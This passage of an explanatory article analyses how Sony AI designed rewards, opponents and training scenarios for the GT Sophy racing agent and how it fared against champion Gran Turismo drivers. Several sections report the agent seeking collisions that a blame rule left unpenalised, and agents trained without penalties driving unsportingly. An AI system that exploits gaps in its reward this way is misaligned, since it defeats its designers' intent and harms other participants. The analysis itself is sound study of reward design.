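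The penalty for contact must be larger when the agent can gain more reward from it. At these weights, the bump at the start of this section, which spins a car that was one metre ahead and leaves it 20 metres behind, earns the agent 10.5 points from the passing bonus. No fixed penalty can guarantee that contact never produces a net gain, since an agent might gain on several cars at once, but the designers can set the penalty high enough to cover the usual cases.

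### Why the fixed penalty worked the second time

A handwritten blame rule penalizes only some collisions, so the agent has an incentive to look for unpenalized ones that gain ground. The any-collision penalty leaves no unpenalized collisions to find. If the agent swerves in front of a rival and is hit from behind, it receives the fixed penalty A regardless of who is at fault under a blame rule. The agent may still find contacts that avoid the additional rear-end and unsporting penalties, but the fixed penalty applies to those too.

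The penalty probably helped reduce blocking for the same reason. None of the three terms specifically penalizes blocking, and the passing bonus encourages the agent to defend its position. But a driver who blocks very late is likely to get hit, and the new reward function penalizes the blocker for that contact too. The agent still receives no penalty for blocking that forces a rival to brake or leave the track without contact.

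The agent was again penalized for other drivers' mistakes, but it did not return to its early timidity, partly because of the size of the penalty. An agent that hits a rival deliberately incurs the full penalty every time, whereas an agent that takes a risk incurs it only when something goes wrong. In the example above, the place is worth 7.5 points, so a fixed penalty of 8 points is enough to make a deliberate bump not worthwhile. If an attempt to pass cleanly carries a one-in-four risk of accidental contact, the same penalty averages only 2 points per attempt, and the attempt is still worthwhile. With a penalty of 40, the average would be 10 points and the agent would do better to stay behind.

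Sony AI gives two other reasons. GT Sophy had become much better at driving near other cars since the first tests, and it had better opponents to practise against. In the example, suppose practice reduces the risk of contact from one in four to one in twenty. Even a penalty of 40 then subtracts an average of 2 points per attempt, so passing becomes worthwhile again. An early agent and a skilled one can therefore respond differently to the same reward function. The early agents avoided other cars partly because they were not good enough to drive next to them.

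Sony AI illustrates the result with a moment from the October race when GT Sophy and an opponent were side by side on a straight. An interactive diagram plots the critic's estimate for every combination of steering and pedals, and readers can move GT Sophy closer to the other car. As the gap narrows, the value of driving straight stays high, while the value of steering towards the opponent drops sharply. An agent with the early fault would presumably have rated braking or moving away more highly. This is a single scene chosen by Sony AI, and driving alongside another car is easiest on a straight.

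The July race is evidence that the new penalties were not enough by themselves, because GT Sophy already had a version of them when it moved over for Yamanaka. The team credits the later improvement mainly to the new training situations, along with a larger network.

### Racing without the penalties

Wurman and colleagues tested the penalties with an ablation at Sarthe, where all three apply. They trained some agents with the full reward function, some without the any-collision penalty and some without any of the collision penalties. Each agent then drove ten seven-lap races in a team of four against four copies of the October GT Sophy. The researchers recorded the average team score (19.5 points is a draw) and the average number of questionable collisions, an automatic count of contacts that might have led to a penalty.

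The agents became noticeably more aggressive as the researchers removed penalties. The article plots the results without listing the numbers, but the axes give a rough idea of the difference. The axis for questionable collisions runs to 120, compared with 50 in a neighbouring plot of the effect of different training opponents. Agents with the full reward function appear in both plots, so they presumably stayed below 50, while at least one agent trained without some of the penalties probably exceeded 100.

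The count of questionable collisions is only a rough guide to what officials would decide, so the opinions of people who watched or raced the agents matter more. Test drivers and stewards judged the agents trained with penalties missing much too unsportsmanlike, and even a high team score would not have made them usable.

The agents without the any-collision penalty are the more informative of the two altered groups. They still lost reward for hitting a car ahead, for sideswiping on the straights and for most contact in bends. They lost none for being hit from behind, so they could swerve or brake in front of a rival without losing reward for the resulting collision. These agents were still too aggressive, which supports Sony AI's view that the fixed penalty closed the loopholes. The experiment did not include the abandoned blame rules. It also did not remove the rear-end or unsporting penalty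 alone, so it can't show how much either penalty contributed.

Removing penalties may not make an agent more successful. In Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues trained agents at Sarthe with reward weights that a program had fitted to examples of aggressive driving. The weight on the collision penalty was close to zero, and the weight on the passing bonus was 2.7 instead of the default 0.5. Against 19 built-in opponents, these agents collided and left the track more often than agents with the default weights, but they did not attempt significantly more overtakes or finish significantly higher. Muslimani and colleagues point out that heavy contact can spin the agent's own car and that running onto grass slows it.

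Fitting the weights to timid driving raised the collision weight to 2.4 and reduced the passing weight to zero. The resulting agents had fewer collisions, tried to overtake less often and finished in worse positions. Both weights changed in each experiment, so the differences do not measure the effect of the collision penalty alone. An agent with no passing bonus has less reason to overtake even if the penalty for contact is small.

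### Whether this amounts to etiquette

One of *Nature's* anonymous referees thought the first draft made too much of racing etiquette. The referee wrote that, after many paragraphs on how hard etiquette was to quantify, the authors seemed "simply" to mean "that certain collisions are not allowed". The referee suggested removing those paragraphs and listing the desired behaviour alongside the other goals of the reward function, and also asked what exactly the authors meant by unsportsmanlike behaviour.

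The team shortened the discussion but defended its main point. Racing allows some collisions, and the criteria for which ones are imprecise and depend on context. An agent penalized too heavily for contact will not pass, and will even leave its racing line to get out of an opponent's way. The team replied that unsportsmanlike behaviour has no precise definition. It had used approximate measurements and asked very good drivers at Polyphony Digital for their impressions. In the second round of review, the referee agreed that the revised article had fully addressed the concerns.

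The objection seems right about the reward function, because all three penalties require contact. The FIA's rules also forbid weaving to defend a position and crowding another car off the track, and an agent could do either without touching anyone. GT Sophy's reward function would not penalise this, and the passing bonus might well reward it.

The team's reply is stronger as a description of the engineering problem. A list of forbidden collisions would have sufficed only if someone could have written it, and the team had already tried that with its blame rules. It settled on simple penalties that misassigned blame in many individual cases, and relied on test drivers to reject agents whose overall behaviour was unacceptable. The drivers could object to blocking or crowding even though the formula had no term for either.

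### The later eight-part reward

Sony AI kept changing the reward function after 2021. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used to train the GT Sophy agent that served as the paper's benchmark in Gran Turismo 7. According to the paper, reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined this version over time. It has eight parts, as the 2021 reward function did, but not the same eight.

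| Purpose | October 2021 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Progress reward | Progress reward |
| Track limits | Penalty when three or more tyres are out of bounds | Penalty for the longest time any one tyre is off course |
| Walls | Wall penalty | Wall penalty |
| Grip | Tyre-slip penalty, except at Sarthe | None |
| Overtaking | Passing bonus | Passing bonus |
| Any contact | Fixed penalty | Fixed penalty |
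| Worse contact | Rear-end penalty, and unsporting-collision penalty at Sarthe | Squared difference in velocity if the agent is at fault |
| Steering | None | Two penalties for unsteady steering |

In the later version, the penalty again depends on which car is judged to have caused the collision. Ma and colleagues call this penalty complex but do not give its rules for assigning fault. If the agent is judged at fault, the penalty is proportional to the square of the difference in velocity. This approach replaces the rear-end penalty's simpler assumption that the car behind is responsible.

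The later version brings back a fault rule, but it guards against the old loopholes by also keeping the fixed penalty for any contact. With the weight of 0.5 from the earlier example, an agent that tricked the fault rule in a collision at 3 m/s would avoid a penalty of 4.5 points but still receive the fixed penalty. If the fixed penalty is large enough, the trick is not worth learning. The fault rule spares the agent a large penalty when another driver causes a hard collision, which presumably matters more in a game for the general public than in a race against four champions.

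One of the new steering terms penalises the size of each change in steering angle, which discourages large, sudden movements. The other penalises frequent changes of steering direction within a short period. Wurman and colleagues had contrasted GT Sophy's steering with the much smoother inputs of Igor Fraga, a champion driver, in a corner at Sarthe. Neither term refers to other cars, but steadier steering may make a car easier for the driver behind to predict, and the penalty for rapid reversals could discourage some weaving, depending on how long a period it covers.

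Other papers from Sony AI describe the penalty for more serious contact without mentioning fault. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025) combines a fixed penalty for any contact with one based on the squared difference in speed, and includes both steering terms. Muslimani and colleagues also describe a penalty based on the squared difference in velocity. These may be shorter descriptions of the same formula, or the researchers may have used simpler versions for some experiments, so of the two contact penalties in the later reward, only the fixed one is clearly defined.

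## Opponents, situations and observations used in training

The reward function sets the penalty for a collision, but an agent has to learn from practice how likely a given manoeuvre is to cause one. Two agents with the same reward function can therefore treat other cars very differently, depending on which opponents they trained against, which situations they met and what they could observe.

### Why copies of GT Sophy were poor opponents

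Self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself, often improves chess and Go programs but was not enough for GT Sophy. A copy brakes for a corner where the agent would, so an agent that follows a copy closely is rarely surprised and has no reason to leave more room. A human who brakes a tenth of a second early at 250 km/h starts to slow about 7 metres sooner than the agent expects. In the earlier example, a follower one metre behind could not then brake in time to avoid contact. The agent has to allow for early braking beforehand, and Wurman and colleagues found that racing only copies left it badly prepared to do so.

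Chess does not have this problem because it is zero-sum. One player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent's poor move can't leave a sound player worse off. Self-play also tends to expose weaknesses in chess, because a copy that finds one wins the game. In racing, a driver who brakes too early can cause a collision for which the stewards punish the car behind. A copy of GT Sophy also has little to gain by testing whether the car behind has left enough room, since the any-collision penalty applies to both cars. Two copies could therefore race for thousands of hours without either learning that the car behind was following too closely.

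Wurman and colleagues built a pool of opponents from the game's built-in AI and from agents they had saved in earlier experiments. Whenever a console started a new practice run, the training program drew opponents at random from this pool.

### One reward function, three kinds of opponent

To measure how much the opponents matter, the team kept the reward function fixed and trained fifteen agents from scratch at Sarthe, five against each of three groups:

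- the built-in AI only
- aggressive opponents, which were earlier agents prone to causing accidents
- the mixture used for the October GT Sophy, which combined the built-in AI with well-behaved earlier agents

Each agent then took the same test as in the penalty ablation. It raced in a team of four against four copies of the October GT Sophy, and a score of 19.5 points meant a tie.

According to Sony AI, the agents trained only against the built-in AI had middling scores and caused many collisions. The agents trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually ends in contact, so they kept away from other cars and were not competitive. Sony AI calls this a kind of "learned helplessness". The agents trained on the mixture scored the most points and had the fewest questionable collisions.

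The same penalty can produce both failures. As a rough example, take the overtake from the last section, which was worth 7.5 points, and suppose the penalty for contact is 20. Against a car that always holds the same line, squeezing past with almost no room might lead to contact one time in fifty. The average penalty is then 0.4 points, so the agent learns to squeeze past. Against a car that swerves at anyone alongside, the risk might be one in two even with a sensible gap. The average penalty is then 10 points, so the agent learns to stay behind. A competent human might make contact one time in ten if the agent leaves a sensible gap and one time in two if it squeezes past. Against that human, the first agent will still squeeze past, with an average penalty of 10 points, and the second will stay behind even though the average penalty for passing with a sensible gap is only 2.

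The comparison slightly favours the mixture, because the October GT Sophy had also trained on it. The five agents trained on the mixture were racing opponents with a background similar to their own, while the other ten faced an unfamiliar kind of opponent. On the other hand, the team entered the final version from each training run, whereas for the October event it had picked the best version by hand. The two failures also differ enough that unfamiliarity alone would not explain them.

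The opponents GT Sophy trained against for the July event were too weak. Sony AI found that once GT Sophy had passed them, they could not catch up, so it had hardly any practice at being overtaken. That helps explain why it braked and let Yamanaka by at Sarthe. J. Christian Gerdes noticed another mistake in July, when GT Sophy tried to pass on the outside at the end of a straight and Yamanaka easily defended against it by braking early and taking the inside of the corner. In Nature's review file, the team replied that the attempt might have worked against the slightly slower opponents used in the July training. The team added that trying had no downside for the agent, since tyre wear and fuel consumption were switched off.

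For the October event, the team built successively better opponents and checked that they were well behaved. It chose them by hand from earlier agents because the results were so sensitive to the choice. An agent could learn to race fairly only among cars that already did so reasonably well. Human judgement of manners therefore shaped the training through the opponents as well as the penalties.

### Practising situations that rarely occur

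Some skills depend on what another car does. In a slingshot pass, a driver follows a rival closely down a long straight, picks up speed in its slipstream and then pulls out to overtake. An agent may get a few chances to do this in a race, or none. If the rival always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can foil it by driving on the left. The agent cannot reach certain situations without its opponents' cooperation, which Wurman and colleagues call the exposure problem.

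The team asked a retired competitive Gran Turismo driver which situations were likely to decide a race on each track, and built practice scenarios around them. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) describes the general scenarios, in which the agent drove with zero, one, two, three or seven rivals nearby. The program randomized the opponents, starting points and speeds. Each run lasted 150 seconds. Because the game allows 20 cars on the track, a console could run several separate groups at once.

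Random traffic almost never produces a properly spaced starting grid or a slipstream pass, so the team created separate scenarios for them. At Sarthe, the agent practised eight-car starts from every grid position, slipstream passes against a single rival, and the final chicane in light traffic. The team chose different corners and straights for the other two tracks.

In some of the slipstream scenarios, the opponent was a simple controller that steered the car back towards a path the researchers had chosen, rather than a trained agent or the built-in AI. This let the researchers make the car drive down the left of the straight in one run and the right in another. A trained opponent would probably have settled on the side that worked best for it.

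Training at Sarthe also included a scenario built from the agent's own errors. One console mostly tested the latest policy instead of collecting training data. If the agent lost control during a test at Sarthe, the program saved the situation from shortly before the error and later started practice runs from there. Wurman and colleagues limited how many of these runs could happen at once so that they would not crowd out ordinary practice.

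GT Sophy faced all of these scenarios from early in training until the end. Song and colleagues had trained their overtaking agent through a curriculum, which presents tasks in stages, but GT Sophy did not need one. A single policy had to handle the start, the slipstream and the empty track in the same race, and later training could easily have overwritten what it had learned earlier.

The training scenarios had missed a situation that came up in the July race. At Sarthe, GT Sophy had qualified with a solo lap nearly 1.5 seconds faster than the humans', yet it took until the last lap to close a gap of roughly one second. Sony AI tested the agent with a rival about 60 metres ahead and found that the agent slowed down for no good reason. The replay buffer contained very few examples of rivals between 30 and 75 metres ahead.

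Lack of practice only partly explained the agent's hesitation around other cars. Its observations included the exact distance and speed of each car within 75 metres, along with a simple indicator that at least one was there. The agent had come to rely on the indicator. In most of its training, a car ahead was presumably close enough to call for caution, but the indicator has the same value for a car at 10 metres as for one at 70. The team removed it, which lost no information, and added practice at catching distant rivals. The remedy did not involve the collision penalties, although the hesitation looked like excessive caution about collisions.

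### Keeping skills once learned

The replay buffer holds 10 million short sequences of driving, and new ones replace the oldest. At ten steps a second, twenty consoles that each recorded twenty cars would refill it in about 40 minutes. In traffic, most cars are opponents, whose driving the program does not store. If each console recorded two cars, a refill would take about seven hours. Training for a race took up to 12 days, so by the end almost all of the agent's experience had been replaced.

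Rare skills are therefore easily lost. If the consoles happen to run few slipstream scenarios for a while, the training batches contain less slipstream driving, and updates for other situations can damage what the network had learned about it. Wurman and colleagues often saw skills disappear between one training epoch (6,000 updates) and the next.

To fix this, they split the buffer into eight to ten tables, one for each scenario or group of scenarios, and took a fixed share of every 1,024-example batch from each table. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026), which still uses this method for Gran Turismo, adds that each table has a fixed capacity, so examples of ordinary driving can't push out the slipstream examples. The team now had to tune two sets of proportions, one for how often each scenario ran and one for how much of each batch came from its table.

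Wurman and colleagues tested the scenarios and the divided buffer in races against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy.

| Training | Average team score |
|---|---|
| Full training | 19.73 |
| Without the scripted opponents | 19.41 |
| Without the slipstream scenarios | 18.57 |
| Without the slipstream scenarios, and with a single undivided buffer | 16.73 |

Removing the slipstream scenarios lowered the score by 1.16 points, and also merging the buffer's tables lowered it by another 1.84. The team did not test merged tables with the slipstream scenarios in place. Merging might have done more harm there, because the agent would have had one more rare skill to lose.

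Removing the scripted opponents lowered the score by only 0.32 points in races against other versions of GT Sophy. Such races are a poor measure of the scripted cars' value, because those cars were there to prepare the agent for humans who might drive on an unexpected side of the straight. A separate test of slipstream passing is more relevant, and the agents with the full training were the most reliable in it. Their success rate still varied from one epoch to the next, so the team couldn't simply race the last version it had trained.

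*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* also uses a successor to the divided buffer in a second game. This method, from *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022), sorts experience into tables by event. A table receives data only when a particular event occurs, such as a certain kind of damage, and stores a limited number of steps for each event.

### How QR-SAC learns from the buffer

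The batches go to QR-SAC, a modified version of a method called soft actor-critic. "Soft" refers to a small bonus for unpredictability. For each control, the policy outputs a preferred setting and a spread around it, and during practice the program picks a setting at random from that range. The bonus favours a wide spread, so the agent keeps trying different ways through a corner instead of settling on one too early.

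The code that Wurman and colleagues published with the article repeats the following steps.

1. Draw 1,024 examples from the tables. Each contains an observation, the action the agent took, the rewards for the next seven steps and the observation after those steps.
2. Add up the seven rewards, discounting the later ones. This covers what actually happened over the next 0.7 seconds.
3. Estimate what follows. The current policy picks an action for the last observation, and the critic predicts 32 values for it, ranging from a very bad outcome to a very good one. There are two critics, and the algorithm uses the 32 values with the lower average, because critics trained this way tend to overestimate.
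4. Combine the two parts into 32 targets:

   targetᵢ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁶r₆ + γ⁷(zᵢ + b)

Here zᵢ is one of the 32 predicted values and b is the unpredictability bonus. With GT Sophy's discount factor, γ⁷ is about 0.93.
5. Move both critics' predictions for the original action towards these targets.
6. Shift the policy towards actions with a high value, measured as the lower of the two critics' average predictions plus the bonus.

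In step 5, the algorithm weights targets above and below each of the 32 values differently, so that the values spread out instead of all moving to the average. For a value near the 90th percentile, a target above it gets about nine times the weight of a target below it, so the value settles roughly where 90% of the targets are lower.

Suppose an overtake earns 20 points nine times in ten and causes a crash that loses 100 points the tenth time. A standard critic learns the average, which is 8. The QR-SAC critic learns about 29 values near 20 and 3 near −100, so it represents the crash separately. But step 6 uses only the average of these values, so the possibility of a crash doesn't make the policy any more cautious than one trained with a standard critic. Gran Turismo's website describes QR-SAC as having "explicitly reasoned about the various possible outcomes" of GT Sophy's actions. This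 fairly describes the critic during training, but the policy that drives the car does not compare possible outcomes in this way.

The seven-step sum speeds up learning. If braking too late leads to a crash three seconds later, a critic trained on one-step sums needs 30 successive predictions to connect the two. With seven-step sums, it needs five. However, an older version of the policy controlled the car during those seven steps, so the critic partly learns the value of outdated driving. Wurman and colleagues did not correct for this, and the longer sums still helped. In solo laps at Lago Maggiore, the average lap time fell from 115.95 seconds with one step to 114.86 with three, 114.47 with five, 114.39 with seven and 114.36 with nine. The team used five steps in July and seven in October.

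Predicting 32 values instead of an average, as QR-SAC does, also made the agents faster. Agents trained with QR-SAC averaged 114.47 seconds, while those trained with ordinary soft actor-critic averaged 115.16. The 0.69-second gap is about three times the margin by which GT Sophy beat Valerio Gallo there.

The reason it helped is less clear. One of *Nature*'s referees asked for a convincing explanation of why this particular problem needed the change. The team replied that it had a hypothesis but would leave the investigation to future work. In the second round of review, this was the referee's only substantial remaining request. The referee said the ablations gave little insight that would carry over to other problems. The team's list of final changes includes published pseudocode and training settings, but no explanation.

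The article's stated reason, that race situations vary, does not fit this result well, because the 0.69 seconds come from solo laps. The agent's partly random practice actions still create some variation on an empty track, but not the kind the article describes. Perhaps a critic that predicts 32 values learns more useful detail about the track and the car than one that predicts a single number. Sony AI has kept the algorithm, and Ma and colleagues used it for their agents in Gran Turismo 7 in 2025.

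### What the training cost

Training the policies for the October race took 12 days on 20 consoles. The team told *Nature*'s referees that it would have taken about 240 days on one console. Each agent's learning ran on only a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor or half of a newer A100. Training was slow mostly because the game could not run faster than real time.

Training the agent to drive alone took ten consoles about eight days, and progress slowed after the first day. Sony AI reports that the agent could complete laps slowly after an hour, matched the built-in AI after eight hours, and was close to the fastest 10% of human players after a day. It then took another eight to ten days to gain the last few seconds. Wurman and colleagues repeated the Maggiore training from 15 random starting points, and all 15 agents became superhuman, most within 10 days and the slowest in 25.

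The comparisons in this section rest on about five agents each because training took so many consoles. At 21 consoles per agent, the fifteen agents in the opponent experiment would have occupied 315 consoles for one to two weeks, nearly a third of Sony AI's supply. The team told the referees that it had chosen many of its settings by trial and error, and that it could say they were good enough but not that they were the best possible.

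### How the agent perceives nearby cars

The agent has to know where other cars are to drive close to them without hitting them. Sony AI tried three ways of encoding their positions for the network, and each left out some information.

The first was a simplified lidar, the distance sensor found on many self-driving cars. The game cast up to two dozen imaginary rays from the agent's car, and each ray returned the distance to the first opponent it hit. The rays could miss a car that was between two of them or behind another car. The distances also did not directly indicate whether a car was speeding up or braking, or whether two neighbouring rays had hit the same car.

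Next, the team laid a grid around the agent's car. Each cell held the position, velocity and steering angle of an opponent whose centre was inside it. If two cars were in the same cell, the grid left out the farther one. When a car moved a few centimetres across a cell boundary, its data moved to a different set of inputs, so the network's output could jump although almost nothing had changed on the track. More data might have fixed this, but the agent trains only on situations it encounters, and human opponents might have driven where its training opponents did not.

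GT Sophy's network receives two lists of opponents, one for cars ahead and one for cars behind, each sorted from nearest to farthest. Each list has seven places, enough for every opponent in an eight-car race, so no nearby car is left out. Zeros fill the empty places. For each car within range, the list gives the position, velocity and acceleration relative to the agent. A car's place in the lists changes only when the running order changes.

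The lists still reduce each car to a single point. If a rival 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide spins sideways across the track, it blocks 4.5 metres of the track's width instead of 2, but its centre may not have moved. A car's velocity usually indicates which way it is pointing, but not when it is sliding, which is when other drivers most need to know.

In other respects, GT Sophy perceived more than a human could. It observed cars behind it as precisely as cars in front, whereas human players have to use mirrors or look round. Wurman and colleagues note that its training opponents also had full visibility, so it never learned to exploit a human's blind spots on purpose. It follows that it never practised against a driver who had failed to notice it. A considerate human might leave such a driver extra room, but GT Sophy's training would not have taught it to do so.

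### An agent that drives from a camera image

Two of *Nature*'s referees would have been more impressed by an agent that worked from the picture on the screen. The team replied that the game could draw only one car's view at a time, so collecting the same amount of experience would have required 10 to 20 times as many consoles.

Sony AI later built such an agent for Gran Turismo 7, first for solo laps and then for races. Hojoon Lee and colleagues describe the racing version in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7*. The agent's policy receives a 64-by-64-pixel image from the driver's viewpoint, with the speed display, track map and rear-view mirror removed. It also receives measurements a real car could make, such as acceleration and steering angle, but no track map or list of opponents.

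The critic receives the track map and the positions of nearby cars, which is possible because it is needed only in training. It uses this exact information to evaluate actions, while the policy learns to choose good actions from the image alone. The policy also has a memory, which the 2021 GT Sophy lacked, so it can keep track of a car that has left the picture and estimate how fast others are moving.

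In ablations on the Tokyo Expressway track, agents whose critic had only the image and onboard measurements failed to finish first in most races, and agents without a memory could not overtake anyone.

In the main test, the agent started last and raced four laps against 19 cars driven by the built-in AI. Lee and colleagues compared it with a version of GT Sophy, a very experienced player who works for Sony, and Mikail Hizal, a Gran Turismo world champion. They recorded the distance between the agent and its best-placed rival at the finish, and the total time it spent touching other cars.

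On the narrow, walled Tokyo track, the camera agent won by larger margins than any of the others. At Spa it matched GT Sophy and beat both humans. At Sarthe it beat the expert and most of the champion's results, but it spent more time in contact with other cars than either the champion or GT Sophy did. Lee and colleagues attribute the extra contact to randomness in the first corner, where most of the collisions happened, and GT Sophy's lower contact time to its exact knowledge of where the other cars were.

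Contact time is a crude measure of etiquette because it ignores fault and counts a gentle rub lasting a second more than a violent hit lasting a tenth of a second. The standard for choosing which saved version to test was also lenient, since a version's contact time only had to be shorter than in the champion's worst run.

The reward weights may also have contributed. The passing bonus had a weight of 3 and the fixed contact penalty a weight of 6. Moving from 10 metres behind a rival to 5 metres ahead therefore earned 45 points, while a brief touch at a closing speed of 1 m/s incurred a penalty of 6.5. If the penalty applies at every step, the cars would have to stay in contact for about 0.7 seconds to cancel the gain. The reasoning in the last section implies that this reward makes a light bump worthwhile whenever it wins a place.

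Lee and colleagues suggest that the camera agent did better in Tokyo because it can see which way rivals are pointing, and so judge gaps more accurately than GT Sophy, which represents each rival as a point. This makes sense on a narrow track with walls on both sides. But the two agents also differed in memory, network design and training methods, and none of the ablations tested the explanation directly by adding each rival's direction to GT Sophy's inputs.

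In Tokyo, Lee and colleagues compared the camera agent with a new agent they had trained using GT Sophy's design, although Sony AI's retrospective states that the camera agent outperformed "the original GT Sophy". Both agents trained only against the game's built-in AI. In the 2021 experiment, agents trained this way collided too often when they raced other opponents. Lee and colleagues varied the power and weight of the built-in AI's cars by up to 25% to make them less alike, but left races against top human drivers to future work.

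## Choosing an agent and racing it against champions

A training run produced a long series of saved policies, and Sony AI had to choose which would race. For solo laps, the team timed the current policy at intervals and kept the one with the best lap. In traffic, the team had no single number to compare. The contents of the replay buffer kept changing, so one version might be slightly better at slipstream passes and slightly worse in a chicane, and the next version might be the reverse. The team told *Nature*'s referees that the last policy was usually not the best.

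### How the team picked a policy

Sony AI saved thousands of policies during its experiments. Wurman and colleagues describe how they narrowed them down for the October race.

1. Each saved policy drove one race against other AI agents, while software recorded measures such as lap time, time off course and collisions. An automatic filter discarded any policy that another one beat on every measure.
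2. The remaining policies took a fixed set of tests, which the team called an n-athlon. The tests covered lap speed and skills such as starting and using the slipstream. A spreadsheet combined the scores into a ranking.
3. A human committee studied the spreadsheet, along with plots and videos, and picked a small group that seemed the most competitive and the best behaved.
4. Every pair of policies in this group met in several races, scored like the real event. The committee compared their points and their collisions.
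5. The finalists raced against test drivers at Polyphony Digital, whose impressions counted in the final decision.

As an invented example of the first step, suppose policy A laps Sarthe in 194.0 seconds and has two collisions per race, B takes 194.5 seconds and has one, and C takes 194.6 seconds and has two. The filter discards C because B is faster and has fewer collisions. It keeps A and B because A is faster but B has fewer collisions. The committee had to decide whether half a second a lap was worth an extra collision, and its members could check on video whether a collision was a harmless rub or a shove.

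The later rounds also guarded against choosing a policy that had mostly been lucky. Among thousands of policies, some will score well in a single race mainly because it was an easy one.

After the July defeat, Sony AI added tests for faults that the earlier ones had missed. One placed a rival far ahead, to catch policies that slowed down for no reason. Another recreated the moment when the agent had braked and let Yamanaka past. Wurman told *MIT Technology Review* (*Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)*, 2022) that the team also tried its agents against top drivers every week or two in the run-up to October.

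Elia Kaufmann, a roboticist at the University of Zurich who had co-written the two earlier papers on racing agents in Gran Turismo, pointed out in the same article that researchers still judged what counted as good etiquette and decided which learned behaviours to keep. He thought it would be interesting to automate that judgement.

### A separate policy for the start at Sarthe

The final chicane at Sarthe is so close to the starting line that the race had to begin from a standstill. All eight cars then accelerated hard towards the first chicane. Eight copies of GT Sophy might get through it fairly smoothly, but with humans in the field some cars always bumped. Sony AI tried many variations of the reward function before it found a policy that drove the start in a way its test drivers accepted, without giving up too many places.

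In the October race, GT Sophy used this starter policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the GT Sophy car in pole position and a human driver's car collided at the first chicane. The agent left the track and dropped to the back of the field, but recovered to win.

Immediately after the official race, the same drivers ran a friendly rematch in which GT Sophy kept the starter policy throughout, and the results were similar. The more competitive policy may therefore have added little, but one extra race is weak evidence.

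### The time trials

Shortly before the July race, three champion drivers each tried to beat GT Sophy's lap time on one track, and all three failed. The attempts took place on 28 and 30 June, according to *Race Together*, Gran Turismo's official page for the events. Each driver was alone on the track but could see a "ghost", a moving image of GT Sophy's car on its own lap.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap (s) | GT Sophy (s) | Margin (s) |
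|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 | 1.547 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 | 0.217 |
| Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 | 1.808 |

Jones said she had been told not to practise or look at GT Sophy's times, so her lap probably understates what she could have done. But the margins at Seaside and Sarthe do not depend on one driver's preparation, because Wurman and colleagues compared 100 laps by GT Sophy with the best laps of more than 12,000 players at Seaside and almost 9,000 at Sarthe. On both tracks, all 100 laps were faster than the best human lap.

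The trial at Maggiore was much closer. Gallo later improved his best time to 114.181 seconds, 0.068 seconds faster than the lap GT Sophy had beaten him with. GT Sophy's average over 100 laps was about equal to the best human time. Gallo was the only player in the Maggiore data who had seen GT Sophy's line around the track, so he may have improved partly by learning from it.

The drivers gave similar accounts of where GT Sophy gained its time. Jones noticed that she braked later than the agent for the first turn, but it left the turn faster and beat her to the next one. Data from Fraga's lap at Sarthe likewise show that in most of the difficult corners he caught up slightly by braking later, then lost more than he had gained because he could not take the corner itself as fast. Fraga said that human drivers usually sacrifice some speed on the way into a corner to get a better exit, while GT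 Sophy seemed able to enter fast and still exit well.

Some of GT Sophy's technique would be hard to copy. Jones described it dropping a wheel onto the grass and skidding into turns. She called this "a controlled crash" and thought she could manage it perhaps once in a hundred attempts. Yamanaka said GT Sophy did original things to make the car faster, and drivers could see that these were reasonable after watching them.

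### The team event on 2 July

Both team events took place at Polyphony Digital's headquarters in Tokyo. Pandemic travel rules limited the human team to players in Japan, but they included some of the best in the world. Takuma Miyazono had won all three titles at the 2020 world finals. His teammates were Yamanaka, Ryota Kokubun and Shotaro Ryu.

The four human drivers raced against four copies of GT Sophy, and everyone in a race drove the same model of car. The humans knew well in advance which cars and tracks they would race. The three races were four laps at Seaside in a Mercedes road car, six at Maggiore in a Porsche racing car, and seven at Sarthe in a Formula 1-like car that exceeds 300 km/h. The eight finishers scored 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, with double points at Sarthe, so the two teams shared 156 points. Qualifying times decided which team started from the odd grid positions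 and which from the even ones.

GT Sophy won the first two races and led 40 points to 38. At Sarthe, the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh, so they won the event 86–70.

Sony AI traced the defeat at Sarthe to three faults. Gaps in training made the agents slow down when a rival was well ahead, and made one of them brake when Yamanaka attacked on the last lap. The third fault was a spin by a car called Sophy Jaune on the sixth lap. In July each GT Sophy car carried one policy for driving alone and another for driving in traffic, and Sophy Jaune switched from the solo policy to the traffic policy in the middle of a turn. The traffic policy normally took that turn on a more cautious line, and it could not control the car at the speed and position it had when the switch happened.

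After the spin, Sophy Jaune was alone on the track and set the fastest lap of the night, at 3 minutes 13.225 seconds. This helped the team work out that the presence of other cars was slowing its agents down.

Yamanaka's pass was the most visible failure, but the humans would still have won 82–74 if GT Sophy had kept second place. The agents had lost more ground earlier in the race, when they were faster than the leaders but could not catch them.

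### What changed before the rematch

In the 111 days available, Sony AI gave the agents more practice at chasing distant rivals, trained them against better opponents and removed the misleading indicator from their observations, as the last section described. It also made small changes to the rewards.

The largest change to the agent itself was to merge the two policies. The team had used two because its traffic policy had not been fast enough to compete when driving alone. Each old network had two layers of 3,072 units, and the single network that replaced them had four layers of 2,048. The new network took longer to train, but it could learn tactics and still drive fast. In its description of the rematch, Sony AI said the new agent was as fast as the old solo policy, but the team told the referees that it was not quite as fast, though much faster than the old traffic policy.

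Using a single policy removed the kind of switch that had caused the spin. Using a separate starter policy at Sarthe reintroduced one switch, but at a fixed distance from the start rather than whenever another car came near.

### The rematch on 21 October

GT Sophy took the first two places in all three races, and no human finished higher than third.

| Races | July: GT Sophy–humans | October: GT Sophy–humans |
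|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore | 40–38 | 54–24 |
| Sarthe, double points | 30–48 | 50–28 |
| Total | 70–86 | 104–52 |

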